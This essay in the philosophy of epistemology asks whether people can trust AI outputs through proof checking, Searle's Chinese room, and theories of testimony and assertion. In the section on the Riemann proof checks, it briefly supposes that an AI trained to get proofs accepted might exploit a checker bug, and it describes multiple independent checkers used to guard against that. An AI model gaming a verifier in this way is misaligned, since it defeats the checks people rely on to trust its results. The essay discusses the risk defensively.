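Suppose the system tells the hiker that three laboratory tests found the water clean this summer, and shows her three genuine certificates. Suppose also that the tests are independent, and that each comes out clean 90 percent of the time if the spring is safe and 30 percent if it is not. If the laboratory ran only these three, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.9 / 0.3)³ = 27. A hiker who began with even odds should be about 96 percent confident that the water is safe.

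But the laboratory may have run ten tests, and the system may have picked out three clean ones. In that case, the hiker has learned only that at least three of the ten tests were clean. A safe spring would almost always produce that result, and an unsafe one would produce it about 62 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is now about 1 / 0.62 = 1.6, and her confidence that the spring is safe should be about 62 percent.

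She could verify every certificate and still not know which of these situations she was in. To interpret the certificates, she needs to know how the source chose them, so she again depends on the source, this time for how it selects evidence. A source that cared about her might choose fairly, but a kind person might also leave out the bad results to spare her worry. A program with a fixed rule to list every test would choose fairly.

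### Proof and its sceptics

A mathematical proof comes closest to the note about the bunks. Its premises are axioms or already proved theorems, and its steps are deductive, so no missing evidence can overturn it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert and does not mention an author. It defines a proof as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ.

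To Nesterov's knowledge, no mathematician has ever submitted an article that keeps strictly to Hilbert's system. Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect other experts to fill in, and who wrote the proof can matter at those places. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says that he reads an AI system's argument with more suspicion than one from a colleague whose work he knows. In his experience, a system can surround a single mistake, such as applying a theorem where it does not hold, with so much sensible mathematics that finding the mistake takes expertise. He regards this as an empirical matter, and thinks that mathematicians should change their practice if particular systems prove to make fewer mistakes than people. He bases his suspicion on error rates, not on any lack of conscious experience or motive.

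The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who accepts it only if the argument leaves no choice. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes up her account in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, and adds that one person often plays both parts, as when someone writing a proof anticipates objections. A careless or indifferent prover does little harm if the sceptic is good enough. But the sceptic has to check the whole proof, and some proofs are too long for a sceptic to check in full.

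### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe had published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs a fifth colour, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a long list. For each arrangement, the computer verified that a map containing it cannot be the smallest one to need a fifth colour, because a four-colouring of some smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. So no map needs a fifth colour. The list had well over a thousand entries and the computer ran for more than a thousand hours, so nobody could repeat its calculations by hand.

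Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem has changed the meaning of the word "proof". He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, and nobody had gone through all of this one. Mathematicians accepted the computer's part because experience had led them to think that the machine and its program worked, much as physicists learn that an instrument is accurate. Tymoczko compared them to imaginary Martians whose mathematical genius, Simon, at first proves his results but later only announces them. The other Martians begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs.

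Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people can know such a theorem a priori, meaning that their justification does not rest on experience. Someone who works through a long proof on paper relies on her eyesight and her memory of earlier pages. Burge thinks that these give her access to the reasoning without being part of the justification for the conclusion, and that a computer can give access in the same way. In his view, people are entitled to accept what they understand and find presented as true, unless they have a reason not to, because intelligible statements normally come from a rational source.

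Burge does not require the machine itself to have a mind, because the rational source he describes can be the people who designed and programmed it. His default also has less force for language models than for Appel and Haken's program, because a language model can write intelligible text whether or not the text is true. Readers who know this often have a reason not to accept what it writes.

Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of justification mathematicians have for believing the four-color theorem, but neither concludes that they should doubt it. Nobody supposes that the computer used in the 1976 proof was conscious or cared about the theorem.

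### What a proof assistant checks

People who accepted Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had to trust a program written for that one problem. A proof assistant replaces that program with a general one that checks proofs of any theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, and so does the Kepler conjecture, Hales's theorem on the densest way to stack spheres, which took about 20 years of human labour to formalise.

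Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, uses type theory, in which each statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose h is a proof of A, and f is a proof of A ⇒ B. Lean treats f as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so f(h) is a proof of B. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that every object in the proof has the correct type. The kernel uses no information about who or what wrote the proof.

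The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This formal statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote two conditions that no number can satisfy together, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a short, correct proof of it.

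Some statements are very hard to inspect. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra known for its long proof. Buzzard says that stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and that he has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem from them. This is reasonable, since a random error would probably have made the theorem false, but a successful proof doesn't rule out an error that made the theorem trivial.

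A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof published with it (recounted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). In such a case, the Lean proof may establish the theorem while the paper still contains a mistake.

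### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges, and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) = 0, s either is a negative even integer or has real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth curve.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, and a reader who misjudged one line in a million would make about 17 mistakes.

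The Lean and Mathlib communities checked it in about a day, using four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

- **Is the statement right?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had vetted it. Unlike the definitions in Axiom's proof, it did not come from the system that proved the theorem.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
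- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's version, and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers in different programming languages. They worked on an inert export of the proof, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

The last question needed more than one checker because Lean has had a bug in its kernel before, and an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit another. One of the extra checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Claude wrote con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That would be worrying if con-leche had been the only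 checker used on Claude's proof, but other people had written the kernel and the third-party checkers. Several checkers, like repeated laboratory tests, give more support the less likely they are to share a fault.

Benjamin Friedman, writing a week before the announcement, said that he believes theorems verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standards, he does not know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis today are also appealing to authority, since they have neither read the proof nor run a checker and rely on the word of people who did. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and a reader who does so no longer needs their word. A defender of the thesis might say that a caring mind is still necessary, because the people who vouch for the result are conscious and have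 reputations to lose, but only readers who don't repeat the check depend on them. A reader who does repeat it still relies on a machine, as Tymoczko said of the four-colour theorem, and she needs evidence that the machine works, but it does not have to care about the result for her to trust it.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Masullo presumably cared a great deal about being right, but Torres relates that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of AI models.

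### Whether a correct proof is enough

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the Riemann proof even though they accepted it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which people can read, came first. A Navier–Stokes proof came second because its paper is readable in principle and its strategy is clear, but it still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

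In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain the dissatisfaction by separating two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to one another and use to make further progress. An enormously complicated logical proof used to be intelligible too, because nobody could have produced it without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think a genuine proof must be both, and conclude that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was an answer to the problem but not yet a solution.

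They applied the same standard to the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that proofs are special because they provide reasons for belief that don't depend on someone's word. A mathematician can in principle check a proof alone, but only if it is shareable and intelligible.

William Thurston's famous *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) took a similar view. In Idrissi's summary, Thurston begins by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He thought people quarrelled over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why it was true and the computer's calculation did not help them, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with the quarrel.

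Others put correctness first. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization. Someone who needs a theorem for a further calculation needs it to be true, and an ugly proof establishes that as well as a beautiful one. Idrissi values explanation most, but he agrees that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if he doesn't find the proof illuminating. If an AI system settled a question in his field and he could not see why the answer was true, he would be glad of the result but would regard the work as unfinished.

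Part of this dispute is about what to call a "proof", which matters little. The two sides hardly differ on whether people should believe the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that a Lean formalization "secures certainty". They also acknowledge that intelligibility without correctness causes trouble, and give an example from Thurston's work. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that his theorem about a large class of three-dimensional spaces was a great insight with incomplete proofs, and that such work can block a field instead of inspiring it. The Lean proof is therefore enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but the objection is a serious one for a mathematician who hopes to use the proof's ideas on other problems.

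### Whose understanding is missing

De Toffoli and Duede want the people who read the Riemann proof to understand it. Their objection doesn't support the thesis, because it isn't about whether Claude understands the proof. If Claude were conscious and followed all 17 million lines with perfect insight and delight, mathematicians would still have the same 17 million lines. But if Claude wrote a clear 80-page account of the main ideas, mathematicians who read it would gain much of the understanding they now lack, even if Claude had no experience at all.

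Alpöge is conscious, has cared about the problem since childhood, and guided the search, yet he has not mastered all the mathematics that the proof uses. His consciousness and devotion have not made the proof intelligible to anyone. He can help by answering readers' questions, and Tao expects digestion to be easier with a human author to talk to. Readers can judge the answers by whether they make the proof clearer.

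Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reach a similar conclusion for science in general. They hold that people can acquire knowledge through testimony, but must grasp something themselves to understand it. They consider the objection that AI systems might become members of the scientific community, so that a system's understanding would count as part of the community's. They reply that even then, a society in which only the machines understood the world could not explain, contest or correct what was done in its name. They would let people use a treatment that an AI system found and trials confirmed, but would record it as verified but not yet understood.

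They do see one advantage in depending on a human expert, because somebody in the community then understands the claim, and others can question that person and hold them to account. This is a reason to want people who understand the claim, and it applies equally to an argument that a person wrote and nobody else can follow.

### Arguments about what is worth doing

Few arguments outside mathematics can be checked by anything like a proof assistant's kernel. A research proposal, for example, argues that an experiment is worth doing, based partly on claims about what other people have tried, whether the method will work and who would use the result. Readers can seldom check all of these claims from the proposal alone.

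In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge such arguments. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the study kept only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for an experienced human researcher.

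Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55. Someone guessing at random would get 46 right on average, and 55 or more about 4 percent of the time. Since 60 percent was also the best score among the models, it is weak evidence that any of them had much skill at the task. The score may be low because there is no automatic check that developers can use to train a model on proposals, as there is for proofs.

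The scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Baig and colleagues state that the labels in *TASTE* record what experienced researchers prefer. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were worth the effort. Khosrowi's objection to systems that predict what scientists will study applies here, since a model could score 100 percent by reproducing the experts' shared prejudices. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

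The human figure is more instructive for anyone who hopes to judge an argument from its text. An experienced researcher is expected to disagree with the label on nearly one pair in four, even after discussion and among pairs that the judges felt sure about, whereas two proof checkers that work correctly cannot disagree about whether a proof is valid. Readers choosing between two proposals therefore have good reason to look beyond the text, for instance at how earlier proposals from the same source turned out.

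## Intention: whether machine text has meaning and counts as testimony

A reader who can check neither a text's reasons nor its source's record has to take the text on trust, as the hiker does when the AI system replies that the spring is safe. Many people think this requires someone behind the text to trust. According to the intention version of the thesis, an output deserves trust only if its producer means something by it and, above all, means to tell the reader something. A lack of intentions could matter in two ways. The reply might have no meaning, leaving the hiker nothing to believe or doubt. Or it might mean that the spring is safe without anyone having told her so, in which case she may not be able to learn this from the reply as she would from the warden of the hut.

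### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that a computer understands nothing of what it writes. Searle discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he did not. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

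Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a room with stories and questions in Chinese, which he cannot read, and English instructions for matching characters by their shapes. He becomes so good at this that his answers are as good as a Chinese reader's, yet he has no idea that they concern a hamburger. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese.
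2. This person would still not understand Chinese.
3. If carrying out the right program were enough for understanding, this person would understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.

The person in premise 1 would have to do a lot of arithmetic. If a language model needs 100 billion multiplications to choose a token, someone who did one per second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years per token. But Searle only needs this to be possible in principle, and premise 2 is hard to deny.

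Critics usually attack premise 3. The systems reply, as Searle calls it, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese although he does not. Similarly, nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese reader's brain to understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still would not understand Chinese, neither would the system.

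That last step does not follow, because something inside a person can do what the person cannot. A tennis player's visual system, for example, works out where the ball will land even if the player knows no geometry. But Searle can fairly complain that his opponents credit the system with understanding because it gives the right answers, when he is asking whether right answers are enough to show understanding. The thought experiment does not settle whether the system understands.

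Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have met this complaint. Searle's instructions pair shapes with shapes, whereas a language model represents each word as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space. Words with similar meanings lie close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Some models also connect words with images and can identify an apple through a phone's camera. But Searle had already considered a robot with a camera, and pointed out that its pictures would reach the man in the room as more symbols. The man could also multiply the lists of numbers without knowing that they had anything to do with shoes. The essay's proposal to define understanding by how a system processes information is stronger, because researchers can then look for it inside a model. Searle would reply that this changes the subject,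 since he doubts that any such processing is enough.

The room's answers are equally good whether or not it understands Chinese. Searle stipulates that they match a native speaker's, so anyone who reads Chinese could pass in a story about a restaurant customer and learn from the reply whether he ate the hamburger. Searle also writes that his desk adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality, and he does not suggest that anyone should doubt its totals.

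### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle thinks his opponents confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and simulated photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar, so he sees no reason to expect a computer that simulates understanding to actually understand anything.

The comparison works for storms because a storm consists of wind and water, and the program contains neither. Arithmetic is different because whether 42 is the sum of 17 and 25 depends only on how the numbers are related. If a program simulates a clerk adding 17 and 25 and gets 42, it has produced the actual sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that people who hold that computers merely simulate thought regard this as "as-if calculation". Searle remarks that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that it means 4. A customer can accept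 both points and still rely on the machine's total when paying a bill.

A proof is like a sum in this respect. Searle's examples show only that some things are like storms, so they cannot settle whether understanding is more like a storm or a sum. Readers can rely on a report without knowing the answer. Forecasters simulate storms because a simulation can indicate whether it will rain tomorrow, even though it makes nobody wet. The hiker needs the reply to match the state of the spring, and it can do so whether or not its producer understands the word "spring".

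### Borrowed meaning

The reply can match the state of the spring only if it is about the spring. Searle holds that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. A thirsty person's thought about water has what is usually called original intentionality, because it is about water whether or not anyone interprets it, while a map has only derived intentionality. If Searle is right, a language model's sentences have derived intentionality at best.

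Text that has only derived intentionality can still be true or false, and it can be tested. A map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong, even though the map has no thoughts, and a walker can discover the error by going to the river. Similarly, conventions shared by English speakers determine when the sentence "This spring is safe to drink from" is true, and a laboratory can test the water.

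The model's sentence differs from a map, though, because the mapmaker meant the map to show the bridge, and perhaps nobody meant anything by the sentence. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They also reject the suggestion that a model borrows its meanings by deferring to ordinary speakers. An example from Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, makes this view tempting. Ants that happen to trace the words "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand have not told anyone anything.

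Even so, a passer-by could read the marks as the English sentence they resemble, look it up, and find that it is true. It would be foolish to believe the sentence because of the ants' trail alone, since their movements have nothing to do with Chad. But if they went on to trace the correct capitals of a hundred countries, anyone who needed another capital would have good reason to rely on their trail. Readers can interpret the marks themselves, but they cannot supply a connection between the marks and the world. A language model has such a connection, which ants lack, because its training text came largely from people writing about the world.

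Readers who supply the meaning of a model's sentences could choose any meaning they liked, and take "safe" to mean "poisonous", but the sentences would then usually be false. A source has a record of success only under a particular interpretation of its sentences. For a model that developers trained on English text and fine-tuned with English-speaking raters, that is the ordinary English interpretation.

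A model might also have some intentionality of its own. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes an influential approach to whether a model's internal states represent things such as grapefruits and governments, or only words. This approach is based on a state's history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why animals have hearts, and training might similarly give an internal state the function of keeping track of grapefruits. The state would then be about grapefruits even if no user ever interpreted it. The paper itself seeks an account that doesn't depend on a state's history. If either account succeeded, it would weaken Searle's position, but the hiker could read and test the reply even if both failed.

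### Speakers who do not believe what they say

Granting that the reply means that the spring is safe, the hiker still has to ask whether she can come to know this on the system's word. Many philosophers think of testimony as handing on knowledge that the speaker already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out this position as the transmission view. Its supporters compare testimony with memory. People cannot know something today by remembering it unless they knew it earlier, and in the same way, they say, a listener cannot get knowledge from a speaker who has none. This leads to a simple argument against learning from machines:

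1. A listener can come to know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it.
2. A speaker knows something only if the speaker believes it.
3. A language model believes nothing.
4. Therefore, nobody can come to know anything on a language model's word.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses counterexamples to argue against the transmission view, and so against premise 1. In one of them, Stella is a creationist who teaches biology to nine-year-olds. She has read the textbooks and, because it is her job, tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she does not believe it. The children believe her, and it seems that they now know this although Stella does not.

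In another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor tells a woman called Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right about such things, but this time her vision stays normal. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later mentions it to her friend Fred. Lackey holds that Persia did not know there was a badger, because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. On Lackey's view, Fred does come to know it, because he has never heard of the drops and knows Persia to be reliable.

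A speaker could regularly say true things while holding false beliefs. For example, a hut warden might confuse the upper and lower springs in his memory and, because English is his third language, also swap the words "upper" and "lower". His two mistakes cancel out, so his directions lead guests to the safe spring. Guests who have followed them for years without falling ill have good reason to keep doing so, because the safety of the water doesn't depend on what he believes.

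Some supporters of the transmission view answer the case of Stella by requiring only that the first speaker in a chain have knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explain. The biologists behind Stella's textbooks knew about *Homo erectus*, and she passed their knowledge on. This answer would also let the hiker learn from the machine if it relayed a report by someone who had tested the spring. It would not cover the biologist's newly designed protein, because nobody knew beforehand that the protein would bind. Persia's case also counts against the revised view, since she is the first speaker in the chain. But her case is less clear than Stella's, because someone might insist that Persia did know about the badger, since her eyes worked perfectly.

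Premise 3 is open to doubt as well. Williams and Bayne describe experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that varied with the truth of the statements the models were processing. When the researchers shifted the activity along the corresponding directions, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. A state that varies with truth and affects the output does part of what a belief does. Williams and Bayne also cite work by Todd and colleagues on internal states that represent a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by intervening on such a state, so the state guides what the system does somewhat as an intention would. But a state that makes a model translate is still very different from an intention to inform somebody about a spring.

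Lackey reserves testimony for persons because, unlike other sources of belief, they have intentions, desires and goals. According to Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), the philosopher Billy Wheeler replied that if a testifier need not believe what she says, it is unclear why an instrument could not testify too. He also pointed to Lackey's own eavesdropping cases, in which people learn from speakers who never meant to inform them.

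### What a speaker's guarantee adds

Other philosophers think that the transmission view and its critics both overlook the relationship between speaker and listener. On the assurance view, someone who tells you something also guarantees it to you, and the guarantee helps justify your belief. Under Edward Hinchman's definition of telling, the speaker must intend the listener to gain a reason for belief, intend the listener to recognise that intention, and intend the reason to come from this recognition. The listener must recognise all three intentions.

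Supporters of this view say that a guarantee is not evidence, because a guarantee must be intentional. An accidental fingerprint in an ice cream shop is still evidence that you were there, but you cannot guarantee something to a friend by accident. If testimony justifies belief by providing a guarantee, then a system without intentions cannot offer testimony, however often its statements are true.

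In Lackey's objection, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn has the same background information as you and judges such remarks equally well, but your friend has guaranteed nothing to her. It is hard to see why your belief that the shop is open should be better supported than hers. If you both walk to the shop and find it closed, only you can complain to your friend. So the guarantee gives you a claim on your friend, but it does not make the shop more likely to be open.

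The definition also requires abilities that most small children lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most cannot recognise intentions about other people's mental states until they are five or six, though they plainly learn from their parents long before that. The same difficulty arises when the child is the speaker. Williams and Bayne give the example of a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may have no intentions about her listener's reasons for belief, but her answer gives the listener good grounds for thinking that she went to the zoo.

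### Informants and mere sources

The assurance view does identify a difference between talking to someone and reading a dial. Edward Craig described it in 1990 as the difference between an informant and a mere source of information, and Miranda Fricker later took it up. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2026) uses a thermometer as an example of a mere source. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but not whether it is honest. They ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know, challenge her, and expect her to take back her mistakes.

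Petruzella argues that people ordinarily treat AI systems as informants when they argue with chatbots, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed at evasive replies. He wants to show that it is inconsistent to do this and then dismiss whatever the systems report about their own inner states. His description of people's habits seems right, but the habits might be mistaken, since people can also plead with a car that won't start.

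Challenging a language model can help because its next reply depends on what the user has just written, and an objection may bring up information that the first reply left out. But a retraction is useful only if the system retracts wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose 10 percent of a system's answers are wrong, and when the hiker objects, it takes back 80 percent of its wrong answers and 60 percent of its right ones. An answer it takes back then has only a 13 percent chance of being wrong. If it took back only 5 percent of its right answers, that chance would be 64 percent. A sincere person's retractions may be more informative than a machine's, but the hiker needs these percentages in either case. When deciding what to believe, she can treat the apology as a reading from an instrument that responds to objections.

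### The loudspeaker at the airport

Freiman and Miller look for a category between informants and thermometers. Their main example is an airport loudspeaker. If an employee announces that a flight leaves from gate 12, the announcement is an assertion, which means the employee puts the statement forward as true and is answerable for it. If a computer announces it in the same words, passengers learn the gate just as well, so Freiman and Miller see no good reason to deny that this is also an assertion of some sort. Elizabeth Fricker calls such computer announcements "fake testimony", but agrees that passengers who find out that a computer made them have no less reason to believe them. In her view, it matters only that the announcement relays something known.

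Freiman and Miller use the term quasi-testimony for language that a machine produces by design, in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony and follows a norm like those that govern testimony. They considered a stricter test, which Wheeler and Philip Nickel had based on a remark by Bernard Williams, that a machine can assert something only if it can be insincere. Some machines pass this test, such as a call centre recording that tells callers they are third in the queue because its designers chose a number that would keep them on the line. An airport loudspeaker cannot be insincere in this way, but Freiman and Miller thought it odd to exclude it for that reason.

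Freiman and Miller kept the prefix "quasi" because machines in 2020 differed from people in four ways: they could not joke, kept to scripts written for one context, made mistakes that no human would make, and lacked moral worth. They gave the example of a computer that charged a driver's credit card 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol. The first two differences have gone, since current language models can make jokes and one general-purpose system can both design a protein and answer a hiker's question. Machines' mistakes still differ from people's, though often in the opposite way, because a language model's errors tend to look reasonable. Whether machines have moral worth depends on open questions about consciousness. Freiman and Miller expected the differences to last as long as machines ran on digital code, but also wrote that they would rethink the notion if machines came to make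 unscripted and playful assertions.

Recent authors disagree about whether AI systems testify. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that they do and considers a separate category for their output unnecessary. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) keeps the ordinary definition, on which testimony requires an intention to communicate, and acknowledges that current systems probably have no such intention. It proposes that philosophers reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists use an analogy as a model.

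The loudspeaker is too easy a case in one respect, because airline staff decide which gate a flight will use and the computer fits their decision into a prepared sentence. Passengers are therefore relying, through the computer, on people who know the gate. When the hiker asks a language model about a spring, it is possible that nobody has ever known the answer, so the hiker may have no such person to rely on.

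### Whether a chatbot can assert

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs need only be probable continuations. Fine-tuning can give the outputs a descriptive function when developers adjust the model's parameters according to whether its outputs are correct. But Butlin and Viebahn think these fine-tuned models still fail the sanction requirement.

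Williams and Bayne explain why. A speaker can be sanctioned in the relevant sense only if other people keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can record how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings makes some chatbots sensitive to such judgments. Butlin and Viebahn add the third condition because of an imaginary thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credibility, but it doesn't seem to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that credibility can matter to a system only if it is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

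They finished the paper in 2024, and by late 2026 the case for a descriptive function had become stronger in some subjects. When developers reward a model for proofs that a program accepts, they shape its outputs by whether the proofs are valid. The case is weaker for claims about mountain springs, which are more likely to be scored by a rater who has never been there. Training on such scores might give outputs the function of seeming correct. A model's outputs could then have a descriptive function in mathematics but lack one when it answers the hiker's question.

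Little has changed on sanctions. A model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is far more capable than a chatbot of 2024, but that does not show that losing credibility would be bad for the model. If it made too many mistakes, its developer would lose customers, which would be bad for the developer. Butlin and Viebahn's verdict therefore still holds if it is put cautiously, as the claim that nobody has shown that current systems meet the sanctions requirement. Showing that they fail it would take evidence that they neither have experience nor care about anything, and Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody knows whether they have experience.

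The thermometer example also gives the requirement only weak support. A thermometer has nothing to lose, but it differs from human speakers in many other ways, such as having a single topic and being unable to give reasons. Any of these differences might explain why people hesitate to say that it asserts anything. Chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements, and Williams and Bayne consider this part of a serious case for calling them asserters. People can also assert things when they have nothing to lose. For example, a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can tell his daughter where the key is. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he belongs to a practice in which credibility normally matters to speakers, but then his words count as an assertion because of the practice, regardless of his present interests.

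Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are proto-asserters, which, like toddlers, have only some of the features of assertion or have them only in part. They deny that a chatbot speaks for somebody else, as a child does when her father sends her to ask for flour, because usually nobody stands behind a particular output as the father stands behind the request. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, attributes the dispute to disagreement about what assertion requires, and holds that machine utterances satisfy different accounts to different degrees. Marsili's view seems right, and it suggests that the hiker's decision to drink should not depend on which account is best.

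### What readers lose if it is not testimony

If the machine's reply is not testimony, what the hiker loses depends on why people may believe testimony. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that listeners need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Followers of Thomas Reid hold that listeners may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Reid's view is more plausible when a stranger in a foreign city tells you the way to your hotel. One of Lackey's cases favors Hume's view: aliens drop a notebook containing what seems to be a report in English that tigers have eaten their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but you don't know what produces such text or how often it is true.

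Denying that a language model testifies changes little for a reductionist, who thinks the hiker would need evidence that a human speaker was reliable too. For a follower of Reid, it means that the hiker could believe the warden by default but would need positive evidence that the machine's replies to such questions are usually true before believing it. Neither view implies that she cannot gain knowledge from the reply.

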